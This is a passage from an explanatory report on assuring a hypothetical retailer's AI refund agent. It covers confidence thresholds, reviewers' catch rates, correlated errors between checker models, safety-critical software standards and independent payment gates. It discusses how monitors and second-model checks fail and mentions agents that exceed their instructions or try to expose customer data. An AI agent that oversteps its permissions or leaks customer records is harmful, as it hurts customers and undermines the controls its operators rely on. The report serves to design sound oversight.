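If the confidence scores were useless, every row would show about 5%. The averages can mislead. Raising the share from 80% to 90% adds 1,000 requests and 125 errors, an error rate of 12.5%, although the average is only 2.5%. The retailer should base its decision on the error rate in the added requests.

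The retailer then needs a second sample to test the threshold. If it sets the threshold just above the agent's most confident mistake in the first sample, the automated cases in that sample will contain no errors, however poor the confidence scores are. Fresh cases give a fair estimate of the error rate, though often a rough one. If the retailer automated 240 of 300 fresh cases and found 3 errors, the observed rate would be 1.25%, but the 95% upper limit would be about 3.2%.

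In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to 16 agent systems that audited hospital records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers chose each threshold on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%.

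The target was modest, since a system that met it could still get almost a quarter of the audits wrong. Chatrath and colleagues also assumed a 90% success rate for reviewers instead of measuring it. A deployer that copies the procedure should use its own reviewers' success rate.

Conformal methods offer a mathematical guarantee without assuming anything about how the model works. Suppose the agent scores each possible decision on a request by how badly it fits, and the retailer has 99 past requests with known right decisions. The retailer takes the 95th lowest of the agent's scores for those right decisions as a limit. For a new request, it keeps every decision that scores no higher than the limit. If the new request is like the old ones, the score of its right decision is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the right decision is kept at least 95% of the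 time. If only one decision is kept, the agent acts on it. Otherwise, staff decide.

The 95% guarantee applies to all requests together. If 80% of requests are left with a single possible decision and every miss falls among them, 6.25% of the automated decisions will be wrong. The error rate for warranty claims could also be far above average without violating the guarantee.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases were equally likely to have come in any order. That stops being true when the mix of requests changes after Christmas, when fraudsters learn which stories work, or when the provider changes the model. Pan and colleagues add that cases in a live stream often depend on one another, which also violates the assumption. The retailer can recalculate the limit from recent cases, but it will always rely on cases from before the change.

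### Where a warning can come from

An agent's own confidence is the easiest warning sign to collect, but it is often a weak one. Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 hard programming tasks, then asked further copies of each model how likely the work was to succeed. Copies of GPT-5.2-Codex that reviewed its finished work estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of its attempts succeeded. Across the three models, AUROC for reviews of finished work was between 0.51 and 0.58. Copies that saw only the task, before work began, did slightly better at 0.53 to 0.64, perhaps because seeing a plausible solution raises confidence even when the solution is wrong. With 100 tasks, though, the difference could be due to chance.

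Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs made it less overconfident. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 but didn't improve for GPT-5.2-Codex. It cost $0.52 a task instead of $0.23, so a deployer can easily afford to try it, but these results are too uncertain to rely on. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have improved more in calibration than in discrimination.

Disagreement between repeated runs can also reveal errors, but only those that vary from run to run. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people on a graduate computing course collected 50 answers to each question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The model was wrong on about 52% of all cases, so strong agreement barely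 indicated correctness.

Agreement worked better for a smaller model that reasoned step by step, whose high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a more extreme result for two small models, where agreement across ten runs barely separated right from wrong (AUROC 0.52 to 0.54) among answers to which the models gave at least 95% probability. A retailer that repeats each decision three times should therefore treat disagreement as a reason to stop, but should not treat agreement as proof that the decision is correct.

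Some developers train a separate program to predict failure from records of past runs. Published AUROCs for these predictors are often between 0.85 and 0.94, but *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a predictor can reach such a score without using any data from the run itself.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two programming tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that always forecasts success on the easy task and failure on the hard one scores 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.50, because it gives every run of that task the same forecast. In two of the large collections of runs they studied, more than 99.93% of the success–failure pairs behind the overall score came from different tasks,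 so the score mostly measured whether a predictor could recognise hard tasks.

In comparisons of successful and failed runs of the same task, early warnings scored only about 0.50 to 0.55. On one collection, the score rose to 0.65 after 20 turns, but an agent may already have acted by then. Stopping doubtful runs early was estimated to increase the number of tasks solved on a fixed computing budget only if the score within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Because that threshold is based on saving computation, a retailer deciding whether to hold a payment would have a different one.

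Training an agent to state better confidence runs into the same limit. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small open model for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of a task. AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 across three simulated environments, but a formula based only on step number and output length matched or beat the trained agent in two of them. In a live environment, the agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one. Customers usually can't train commercial models this way.

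Deployers usually cannot read a model's internal activity, which sometimes contains more information than its answers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a simple detector that used this activity in five models to identify deliberately inserted errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. But it did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer, which is what a deployer needs to know.

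Simple rules based on the type of case can predict failure surprisingly well by comparison. Using runs from 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.826 from each task's subject and difficulty rating. Those ratings were unusually informative, since the failure rate rose from 31% on the easiest tier to 96% on the hardest. With only the text of a software problem and the name of its project, the researchers reached an AUROC of about 0.60.

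The retailer can calculate the value of such a rule from the test it has already run. In its invented operational profile, missing parcels, discounted sets and warranty claims have the highest failure rates and make up 20% of requests. Routing all three to staff would cover about 41% of the errors, well short of the 80% caught by the imagined flag, but the rule requires no extra model and staff can understand it. Ranking requests by type alone gives an AUROC of about 0.68. Any product sold to predict failures should have to outperform this rule on the retailer's own cases.

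The rule works because the retailer only has to decide who should handle a request, without knowing whether this particular run will go wrong. If failures are equally common across all types of request, the retailer has to catch them after the agent has decided.

### Whether people can foresee the failures

Staff who use an agent form their own views about what it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples across 79 tasks of people seeing a model get something right or wrong and then judging where else it would succeed. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' performance did not always match their predictions. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the cases people chose to give it. This is probably because an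 impressive answer leads people to trust a model with similar problems that it can't solve.

That study used older models, and experience with one agent on one job may help people predict its failures better than a few examples would. However, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied greatly even between prediction tasks built from the same dataset, so an agent that handles returned kettles well may still mishandle broken ones. It also found that a model's rating of its own skill at a task was a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance.

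The retailer can test at low cost whether its staff can foresee the agent's failures. Experienced clerks rate how likely the agent is to fail on each test case before anyone sees its decisions. The retailer then calculates the AUROC of their ratings. If it is higher than the AUROC of the rule based on request type, the clerks' reasons may suggest a better rule.

### How many errors reviewers catch

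After the agent makes a wrong decision, a reviewer has to recognise the error. The earlier estimate was that people caught about 65% of failed business tasks, and other studies also find that people miss plausible errors.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. They ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defects, and some misread evidence of a defect when they had it.

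Better displays don't necessarily help people judge an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With an existing display that listed the agent's steps, participants missed small but important errors. A new display showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. With it, people found errors faster and were more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A retailer that judged this display by reviewers' speed or their opinions of it would have wrongly concluded that it made their reviews more accurate.

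Experts miss errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises two trials of scientific peer review on papers with known errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and a short training course helped only modestly. Judging a refund is much easier than judging a scientific paper, so the retailer's staff should do better, but the retailer can't assume how much better.

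Catching errors can depend more on how much a reviewer looks up than on how much the reviewer knows. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check AI-written drafts, some with planted errors, against company accounts. The reviewer caught none of the errors when it could not look up any lines of the accounts, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. The study used only 25 faulty drafts at each level and did not test people. Still, a clerk who approves a refund without opening the warehouse's inspection record is much like the reviewer with no lookups. The retailer can log whether its clerks open the record and test how their catch rate changes when they are required to open it.

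### Adding a second checker

Many deployers will want a second model to check the first because the check is instant and cheap. Suppose each model errs on 5% of the retailer's 10,000 requests, and the only possible decisions are to pay or refuse. Both models will be wrong on 25 requests (5% of 5%) if their errors are independent, but on 200 if the checker repeats 40% of the first model's 500 errors.

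| | Independent errors | Checker repeats 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,200 |
| The models disagree | 950 | 600 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 200 |

The checker with shared errors also raises fewer alarms. A manager who saw staff handling 600 disagreements instead of 950 might think the system had improved, even though eight times as many errors were getting through.

For two models with the same error rate p, a correlation r between their errors gives:

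share of cases on which both are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

At p = 5%, it takes a correlation of only about 0.37 to produce the 200 shared errors.

Engineers once hoped to avoid such common-cause failures by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and letting the programs vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how 27 programmers at two universities, without communicating with one another, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in difficult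 geometric calculations.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the model or the language didn't remove the overlap, much of which came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

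Majority voting still cut failures by about two-thirds. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed less than once in the million cases on average. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar shortfall on 224 programming problems. Groups of three and five programs achieved only 43% and 44% of the improvement that independence would have given, and less than 30% when one model wrote every program in the group.

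Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so a deployer can't avoid shared errors by buying two of the most accurate models. The paper also found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models, because it marks wrong answers correct when it would have made the same mistake.

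Adding more models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote had no way to identify which one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent judges when judging how pairs of sentences relate.

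*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between different models' errors in a test where models chose the better of two answers. If the retailer's two models had that correlation, both would be wrong on about 139 of its 10,000 requests. Varying the model family, the style of instructions or the training run did not remove the shared errors. The correlation for the retailer's models could be higher or lower, since none of these studies tested refund decisions.

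A second model is still worth having in this example because it reduces undetected errors from 500 to between 25 and 200. It catches more errors when the decision has many possible results. If the agent pays $50 and the checker calculates $70, the disagreement reveals an error even if both amounts are wrong. The retailer can also give the checker evidence the agent didn't have, since a different model reading the same out-of-date policy page may well repeat the mistake.

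### Counting the failures that pass every check

Because checks can miss the same failures, the retailer has to measure them together. It could do so as follows:

1. Collect known failures. These include the real ones from earlier tests, and others that staff make by altering correct decisions, with examples of every failure mode on the worksheet.
2. Mix them with correct decisions, so that reviewers don't know which cases are wrong and don't expect an error in every case.
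3. Fix the confidence threshold, the checker's instructions and the time each reviewer has, using the same settings as in normal work.
4. Put every case through every check in a test copy of the system. Record each verdict separately, including for cases that an earlier check would have stopped.
5. Count the failures that no check stopped, and the correct decisions that at least one check stopped.

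Suppose the retailer does this with 200 known failures. Its software rules miss 100 of them, the second model misses 80, and staff miss 70. Multiplying the three miss rates gives an estimate that 7% of failures, or 14, will pass all three checks. The retailer finds that 44 do, or 22%. If the agent makes 500 errors a month and they resemble the test failures, about 110 will get through instead of 35. The 95% interval for the share that passes runs from 17% to 28%, or about 84 to 141 errors a month.

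The separate verdicts also show which check to improve. If staff catch almost nothing that the second model misses, having them review its approvals wastes their time. They might be more useful handling requests that need a phone call or a look at the goods.

The retailer should also break the results down by failure mode and severity class, because the total can hide a dangerous gap. Even if the checks stop all ten planted data exposures, the 95% upper limit on the share they would miss is 26%. Planted failures may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so the retailer should compare the two catch rates and give more weight to real failures where it has enough of them.

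Once the agent is working, staff should keep checking a random sample of the decisions that passed, because improving how well an AI flags the errors it can detect won't reveal the kinds it can't. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payments in the US food-assistance programme. Even when the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only the cases it flagged brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27. The detection rates in the simulation are assumptions.

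If 110 errors a month pass the retailer's checks, a random sample of 500 completed requests will contain about six. Staff who catch 65% of them will find about four, at a cost of $2,000 in review time. A sample that small won't reveal a modest change in the number of errors getting through, but it would probably reveal a tripling.

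## What carries over from assurance of safety-critical software

Aircraft, medical devices and chemical plants depend on software that should fail too rarely for anyone to measure the rate. Engineers base their confidence in it on how a team built the software and on safeguards that limit the damage if it fails. The retailer can't measure its refund agent's rarest failures either, but it can copy some of these practices. Other practices depend on the developer being able to inspect the software and show how it works, which a company that buys a language model can't do.

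### How the standards reach confidence

An aircraft maker starts with the worst effect a failure could have. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts failures into five classes, from no effect on safety to multiple deaths. The class determines how improbable the failure must be and how much work the software needs under DO-178C, a standard that the aviation body RTCA published in 2011.

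| Worst effect of a failure | Limit on average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 | Each condition changing a decision by itself |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
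| Major: much harder work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 | Every statement in the code |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | None | D | 26 | 2 | No set coverage |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 | 0 | No set coverage |

Many of the objectives concern tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. Suppose the retailer writes a payment rule in ordinary code: pay if the goods passed inspection, the purchase is no more than 30 days old, and the refund is no more than $200. Level A would call for at least four tests, one in which all three conditions hold and one for each condition in which only that condition fails. Testing every combination would take eight. If the programmer forgot the 30-day condition, the tests could still cover all the code, because the missing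 condition has no code to cover. Tracing would reveal the omission, because the team would find no code for that requirement.

DO-178C also controls the development process. The team must plan its work, identify every version, record problems, and repeat the checks that a change affects. At level A, someone other than the developer must confirm that 30 of the 71 objectives are met.

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, scales effort in a similar way. It gives each safety function, such as an emergency valve that shuts when pressure rises too high, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. In the 2010 edition, a SIL 1 function that acts on demand may fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times on average. Each further level is ten times stricter, so the range for SIL 4 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. (Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as 1 in 100,000, the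 strict end of that range.) Higher levels also call for stricter programming techniques and assessors with greater independence, from another person at SIL 1 to another organisation at SIL 4.

None of these numbers is a measured failure rate for software. The FAA defines its probability as the number of failures engineers predict over the life of every aircraft of a type, divided by the expected flying hours. Engineers calculate it largely from the failure rates of physical parts, and DO-178C warns against treating a software level as a failure rate. The FAA intends the numbers to support engineering judgement, not replace it. A vendor that claimed its agent met the aviation target of one in a billion would be presenting a prediction about an aircraft system as a measurement of software.

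The FAA also has a rule that doesn't depend on probabilities. Designers must assume that any single part will fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the failure isn't catastrophic. Multiple failures count as one unless someone can show that they are independent. By this rule, the retailer should treat its agent and a checker that runs on the same model as a single part.

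### What breaks with a bought model

Conventional assurance begins with a complete specification. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training data rather than written requirements. The retailer can write a rule such as "never refund more than the customer paid", but it can't specify in advance how the agent should judge every claim about a broken kettle.

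Even where the retailer has a requirement, it can't trace that requirement to anything inside the model. People can't interpret the numbers a model learns, so no reviewer can point to the ones that implement the 30-day window. Measures of test coverage also fail, because every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree. A single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A reviewer would learn a lot about the retailer's payment rule from the four tests, but almost nothing about its agent.

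A developer could partly make up for this with evidence about training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects aviation developers to document a model's history from the raw data to the final version, and to show that the datasets suit the intended use. A company that buys access to a commercial model has none of these records, and the vendor is unlikely to hand them over.

The vendor may also change a hosted language model without notice. In EASA's approach, a developer that changes the hardware or software running a model must work out which evidence to renew, because approval doesn't carry over automatically. The FAA plans to start with models that stay fixed after training. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe machine-learning outputs as neither random nor unpredictable, since a model responds consistently to similar inputs. That is more plausible for a small network on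 an aircraft than for the hosted model that gave 80 different texts in reply to 1,000 identical requests.

One of the first machine-learning functions to go through the FAA's process shows how much easier assurance can be in aviation. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used a compact neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. It deliberately chose a level D function, because the pilot always decides whether to follow the suggestion. Collins gave the FAA the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results, and the two agreed on what evidence would be enough. The retailer could describe its agent's operating conditions and produce test results, but it couldn't provide the model's design or training data. It also wants the agent to pay refunds without anyone approving each one.

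### Software of unknown provenance

Medical device makers have long used software they didn't write, such as operating systems and databases. Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, a component is software of unknown provenance (SOUP) if it is generally available and wasn't developed for a medical device, or if adequate records of its development don't exist. By analogy, a language model inside a refund agent fits both descriptions.

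The manufacturer has to record the component's supplier and exact version, what it needs the component to do, and the hardware and software the component needs to run. It checks the supplier's published list of known defects for any that could lead to harm, and it plans how it will evaluate updates. The retailer can document the same things for its model in a page or two. For instance, it might require a decision in a fixed format within 20 seconds and then test whether the model meets that requirement.

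The standard's method for classifying software is more useful. The manufacturer assumes a 100% probability that the software will fail, then assesses how serious the harm would be with any controls outside the software in place. If an independent device stops an infusion pump before it can deliver a dangerous dose, the software that controls the pump may need less rigorous development. The retailer can apply the same assumption to the worst failures on its worksheet. For example, it would assess what happens when the agent tries to send one customer's address to another, rather than estimate how often that will happen.

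The retailer can't meet two conditions that make SOUP manageable. A device maker normally installs a fixed copy of a database and chooses when to update it, whereas the vendor of a hosted model controls the copy. A database supplier can also report a specific defect, such as a wrong result when two users edit the same record, and the device maker can work around it. Model vendors can warn that a model sometimes exceeds its instructions, but they can't list the messages that will cause this.

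### Proven in use

Another way to accept software without its development records is to rely on its operating history. IEC 61508 allows a proven-in-use argument when records show that a component has worked in a specific configuration, under conditions close enough to the new ones, and that dangerous faults are unlikely enough. Its users must also have recorded failures reliably.

In an invented example, a vendor tells the retailer that its refund agent has handled 3 million requests for other companies with no known exposure of customer data. The retailer can use the 3/n bound for clean records to see how much of that history applies to its own agent.

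| Requests that count | Number | 95% upper limit on exposures |
|---|---|---|
| All requests the vendor reports | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Those handled by the current model version | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Those with the same tools and permissions as well | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| The same 60,000, if customers report only half of exposures | Equivalent to 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At the last limit, the retailer could still have one exposure a month, which is the rate it had already assumed in its invented estimate. It has learned almost nothing about its own risk from 3 million clean requests.

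The retailer can build its own record instead, but it has to start again with each new model version. If the vendor retires each version after six months, the retailer will have handled at most 60,000 requests on any one of them. From use alone, it can therefore never establish an upper limit on the rate of severe failures below 1 in 20,000, even if every request is clean and its checks would catch every exposure. The record is much more useful for common errors, because six months of requests would contain about 3,000 of them.

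Proven-in-use arguments work better for the ordinary software around the model than for the model itself. The database rule that shows shoppers only their own orders may have run unchanged for years, and the retailer can inspect it. The argument would still depend on the agent using the rule the same way the online shop does.

### Hazards without a fault

A car's camera can work perfectly and still mistake a shadow for an obstacle, making the car brake hard on a motorway. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards like this, which arise because a function isn't good enough for the situation rather than because something has broken. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying on an assistance system to do more than it can.

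The standard classifies driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, that make an ordinary situation dangerous. They improve the function or restrict where it operates to reduce known hazards, and they test widely to find unknown ones. They keep watching for new hazards after the car goes on sale.

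Most of the refund agent's failures are of this kind. In the retailer's test, the agent often made mistakes with items from discounted sets, perhaps because returning one item can cancel the discount on the others. The retailer can record "item from a discounted set" as a triggering condition and send those requests to staff, as a carmaker might disable a function in heavy rain.

The retailer can also estimate what share of future failures will be of kinds it hasn't seen. The Good–Turing estimate of this share is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures observed. If staff sort 30 failures into kinds and three kinds appear only once, the estimate is 3/30, or 10%. With 500 failures a month, about 50 would be of unseen kinds. The estimate is rough for so few observed failures, and it assumes that next month's requests resemble the ones in the test.

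Carmakers have an advantage because they can redesign the function. A retailer that finds a triggering condition can narrow the agent's work or reword its instructions, but it can't retrain a commercial model. ISO 21448 also leaves deliberate attacks to other standards, but some of the retailer's customers will keep trying stories until one gets them a refund, so the retailer has to search for triggering conditions that a fraudster could create on purpose.

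### Letting a simple component enforce the limits

None of these precedents can make a bought language model as trustworthy as level A software, so engineers have to get their confidence from something other than the model. A chemical plant may use a complicated system to run a reactor efficiently and a separate, much simpler one to shut it down if the pressure gets too high. The plant's safety then depends mainly on the simple system, which people can specify, inspect and test.

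This design treats the complicated component as untrusted. Pan and colleagues apply it to agents by turning an agent's operating rules into permissions and independent "policy gates" that the agent cannot waive.

For the retailer, the simple component could be a payment gate, a short program that holds the only credentials for sending money. The agent can request a refund through the gate, but it cannot issue one itself or change the gate's rules.

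| The gate pays only if | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| The refund is no more than $200 and no more than the customer paid for the item | The gate holds it for staff to decide |
| The item has no earlier refund | The gate rejects it |
| The goods passed inspection | The gate holds it until they do |
| The day's total stays within $30,000 | The gate holds it until a person has checked the day's payments |
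| The request has waited one day | Staff can still cancel it |

If the gate can't reach the inspection records, it holds the payment. A careless programmer might instead let refunds through during an outage to spare customers a delay, and a fraudster who noticed could then wait for an outage to claim a refund.

The retailer also has to set the limits with care. Suppose it normally pays 250 refunds a day, averaging $60 each, or $15,000 in total. After Christmas, refunds rise to 600 a day, or $36,000. The gate would then hold the last 100 refunds every day, and checking them would cost $400 in staff time. Tired staff might start approving the whole batch without looking. The retailer could raise the cap for January, but that would also raise the most it could lose in a day.

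A gate makes it much easier to bound the rate of rare failures. Suppose the agent tries to expose customer data once in 10,000 requests, and the retailer also applies its check on opened records to outgoing replies, as a second gate. If that gate misses one attempt in 100, exposures will reach customers once in a million requests, or about once every eight years, and the average loss will fall from $20,000 a month to $200. The retailer would need 3 million clean requests, or 25 years of traffic, to show such a low rate by testing the agent alone. It can show that the gate misses no more than one attempt in 100 with about 300 attempted exposures, if the gate blocks all of them.

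The calculation depends on those 300 attempts resembling the ones the agent will make. If all 300 involve opening a stranger's order, they don't show what happens when a warehouse note on the customer's own order mentions somebody else's address. The one-in-100 figure also wouldn't apply to an attacker who found such a gap.

The gate must also be independent of the agent. If it relies on an "inspection passed" field that the agent can edit, one mistake by the agent makes both the agent and the gate fail. A second language model is a poor choice for the gate, because the retailer would have to trust another component that nobody can fully specify. A few hundred lines of ordinary code can fully meet the conventional standards. The retailer can trace each rule to its tests, ask an engineer who didn't write the gate to review it, and repeat every test after a change.

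### What the payment gate misses

The gate checks only requests to pay, so it can't catch the error when the agent tells a customer that a valid refund isn't due. In the retailer's figures, these wrongful refusals make up 300 of the 500 ordinary errors each month and cost $6,000. Stopping a reactor usually makes it safer, but refusing a refund harms a customer who is owed one, so the safe state for a doubtful refund is to have a person decide it.

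If the agent refuses 2,000 requests a month, having staff review every refusal would cost $8,000 and prevent at most $6,000 in losses. A simple rule could pick out the refusals that conflict with the records, where the goods passed inspection and the purchase is less than 30 days old. If 400 refusals meet that description and 200 of them are wrong, reviewing them would cost $1,600 and prevent up to $4,000 in losses. The retailer's accounts also understate the harm, because customers who give up without complaining cost it nothing, so it might reasonably review more refusals than these figures justify.

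Some wrongful payments will also get through. A customer who claims a parcel never arrived has nothing to send back, so the gate needs other evidence, such as the courier's delivery record. That record may be wrong, and it can't show whether a neighbour took the parcel. The gate also wouldn't stop an agent from promising a customer free repairs, because no money moves when the agent makes the promise.

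The gate can also enforce a mistaken rule perfectly. If someone enters the old 60-day return window, every test based on that requirement will pass. DO-178C and IEC 61508 require extensive review of requirements because correct code can't make up for a wrong requirement.

### Guidance written for AI

Standards bodies have spent several years adapting these methods to AI, and much of their work is still in draft. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The retailer's gate uses the third arrangement. TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into classes according to whether engineers can assure it with existing safety standards, with additional methods, or with no known method. A hosted language model that makes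 the safety decision itself probably belongs in the class with no known method.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but doesn't set requirements that a company could certify against. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. Part 1 still covers the conventional safety function, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Part 3 gives examples, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of it in April 2026. TR 5469 was still current that August.

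In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles as a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. It is designed to work alongside ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, and to connect the assurance of an AI component to the safety of the whole vehicle. A retailer can likewise connect the assurance of an AI component to the safety of the whole system, but much of the specification's detail is written for manufacturers that control how they develop their AI.

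Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is moving cautiously. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept only models trained in advance on labelled examples, and none in software at the two most critical levels. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal leaves generative AI for later and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

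EASA's exploratory guidance goes further, with a draft of its third AI concept paper adding systems that operate with the human user at a distance or absent (EASA, 2026). The draft was released in June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. The retailer's agent has about that much autonomy, though with far less at stake.

The machine-learning standard that aviation developers would follow, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and lists a companion document on reinforcement learning as due in mid-2027. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

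Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021, and anyone can use its guidance now. It takes a team through six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the team gathers evidence for a written argument that the component is safe enough for its use. The retailer can set the scope, write the requirements, verify the agent on its own cases and assess the deployment, but only the vendor can manage the training data and train the model. If the retailer leaves those two stages blank, anyone reading the argument can see how much of it depends on testing and outside limits.

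### Whether this is too much for business software

Producing the full evidence that DO-178C requires for aircraft software would cost far more than the $20 refund mistake it was meant to prevent. Nobody can show exactly how much each practice in such standards contributes, because the failures they aim to prevent are too rare to measure reliably. A company that copied the paperwork without the reasoning behind it could spend a lot and still be exposed to failures.

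The standards themselves require more effort for some software than for other software. DO-178C sets no objectives for software whose failure has no effect on safety. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) argues that effort should match both the risk and how heavily people rely on the AI. It suggests that a tool may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. On that principle, the retailer could put little effort into assuring the agent's arithmetic if the gate recalculates every refund, and concentrate on decisions that nothing else checks.

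Gutfraind and Bier offer a similar filter for business software, choosing safeguards by the system's value and complexity, the available resources, and whether anyone is likely to attack it. A simple reporting tool for trained staff may need only restricted access and a design that fails safely. More valuable systems may justify automatic anomaly detection, formal searches for hazards, and monitoring after release. They describe a project that considered more than 100 risk-reduction strategies from other fields for a language-model system that made things up. The reviewers judged 15% to be highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31%. The reviewers were judging promise for one system, without measured results, but their judgements suggest that a deployer should choose from the catalogue instead of adopting all of it.

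The retailer can check whether its data gate is worth the money. Suppose the gate costs $40,000 to build and test and $2,000 a month to maintain. It lowers the average loss from exposures by $19,800 a month, so it pays for itself in a little over two months. A shop with 200 requests a month would expect an exposure about once in four years, for an average loss of $400 a month. The same gate would never pay for itself there, because maintaining it would cost more than the losses it could prevent.

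So the objection is partly right. A failure does less damage at a smaller business, but a control often costs just as much to build. The small shop would do better to use permissions its software supplier already provides, or an agent that drafts replies and has no access to other customers' records. Where a platform offers narrow credentials, they can take minutes to set up, and PocketOS lost its database because it lacked one. If no cheap limit is available and the shop couldn't survive the loss, it can leave that task to a person.

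### Which practices transfer

| Practice | Does it transfer? | What it means for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Match effort to the worst consequence | Transfers | Work hardest on data exposure and repeated payments, and accept small mistakes that staff can undo |
| Enforce limits outside the untrusted component | Transfers | Give payment credentials to the gate and hold doubtful cases for staff |
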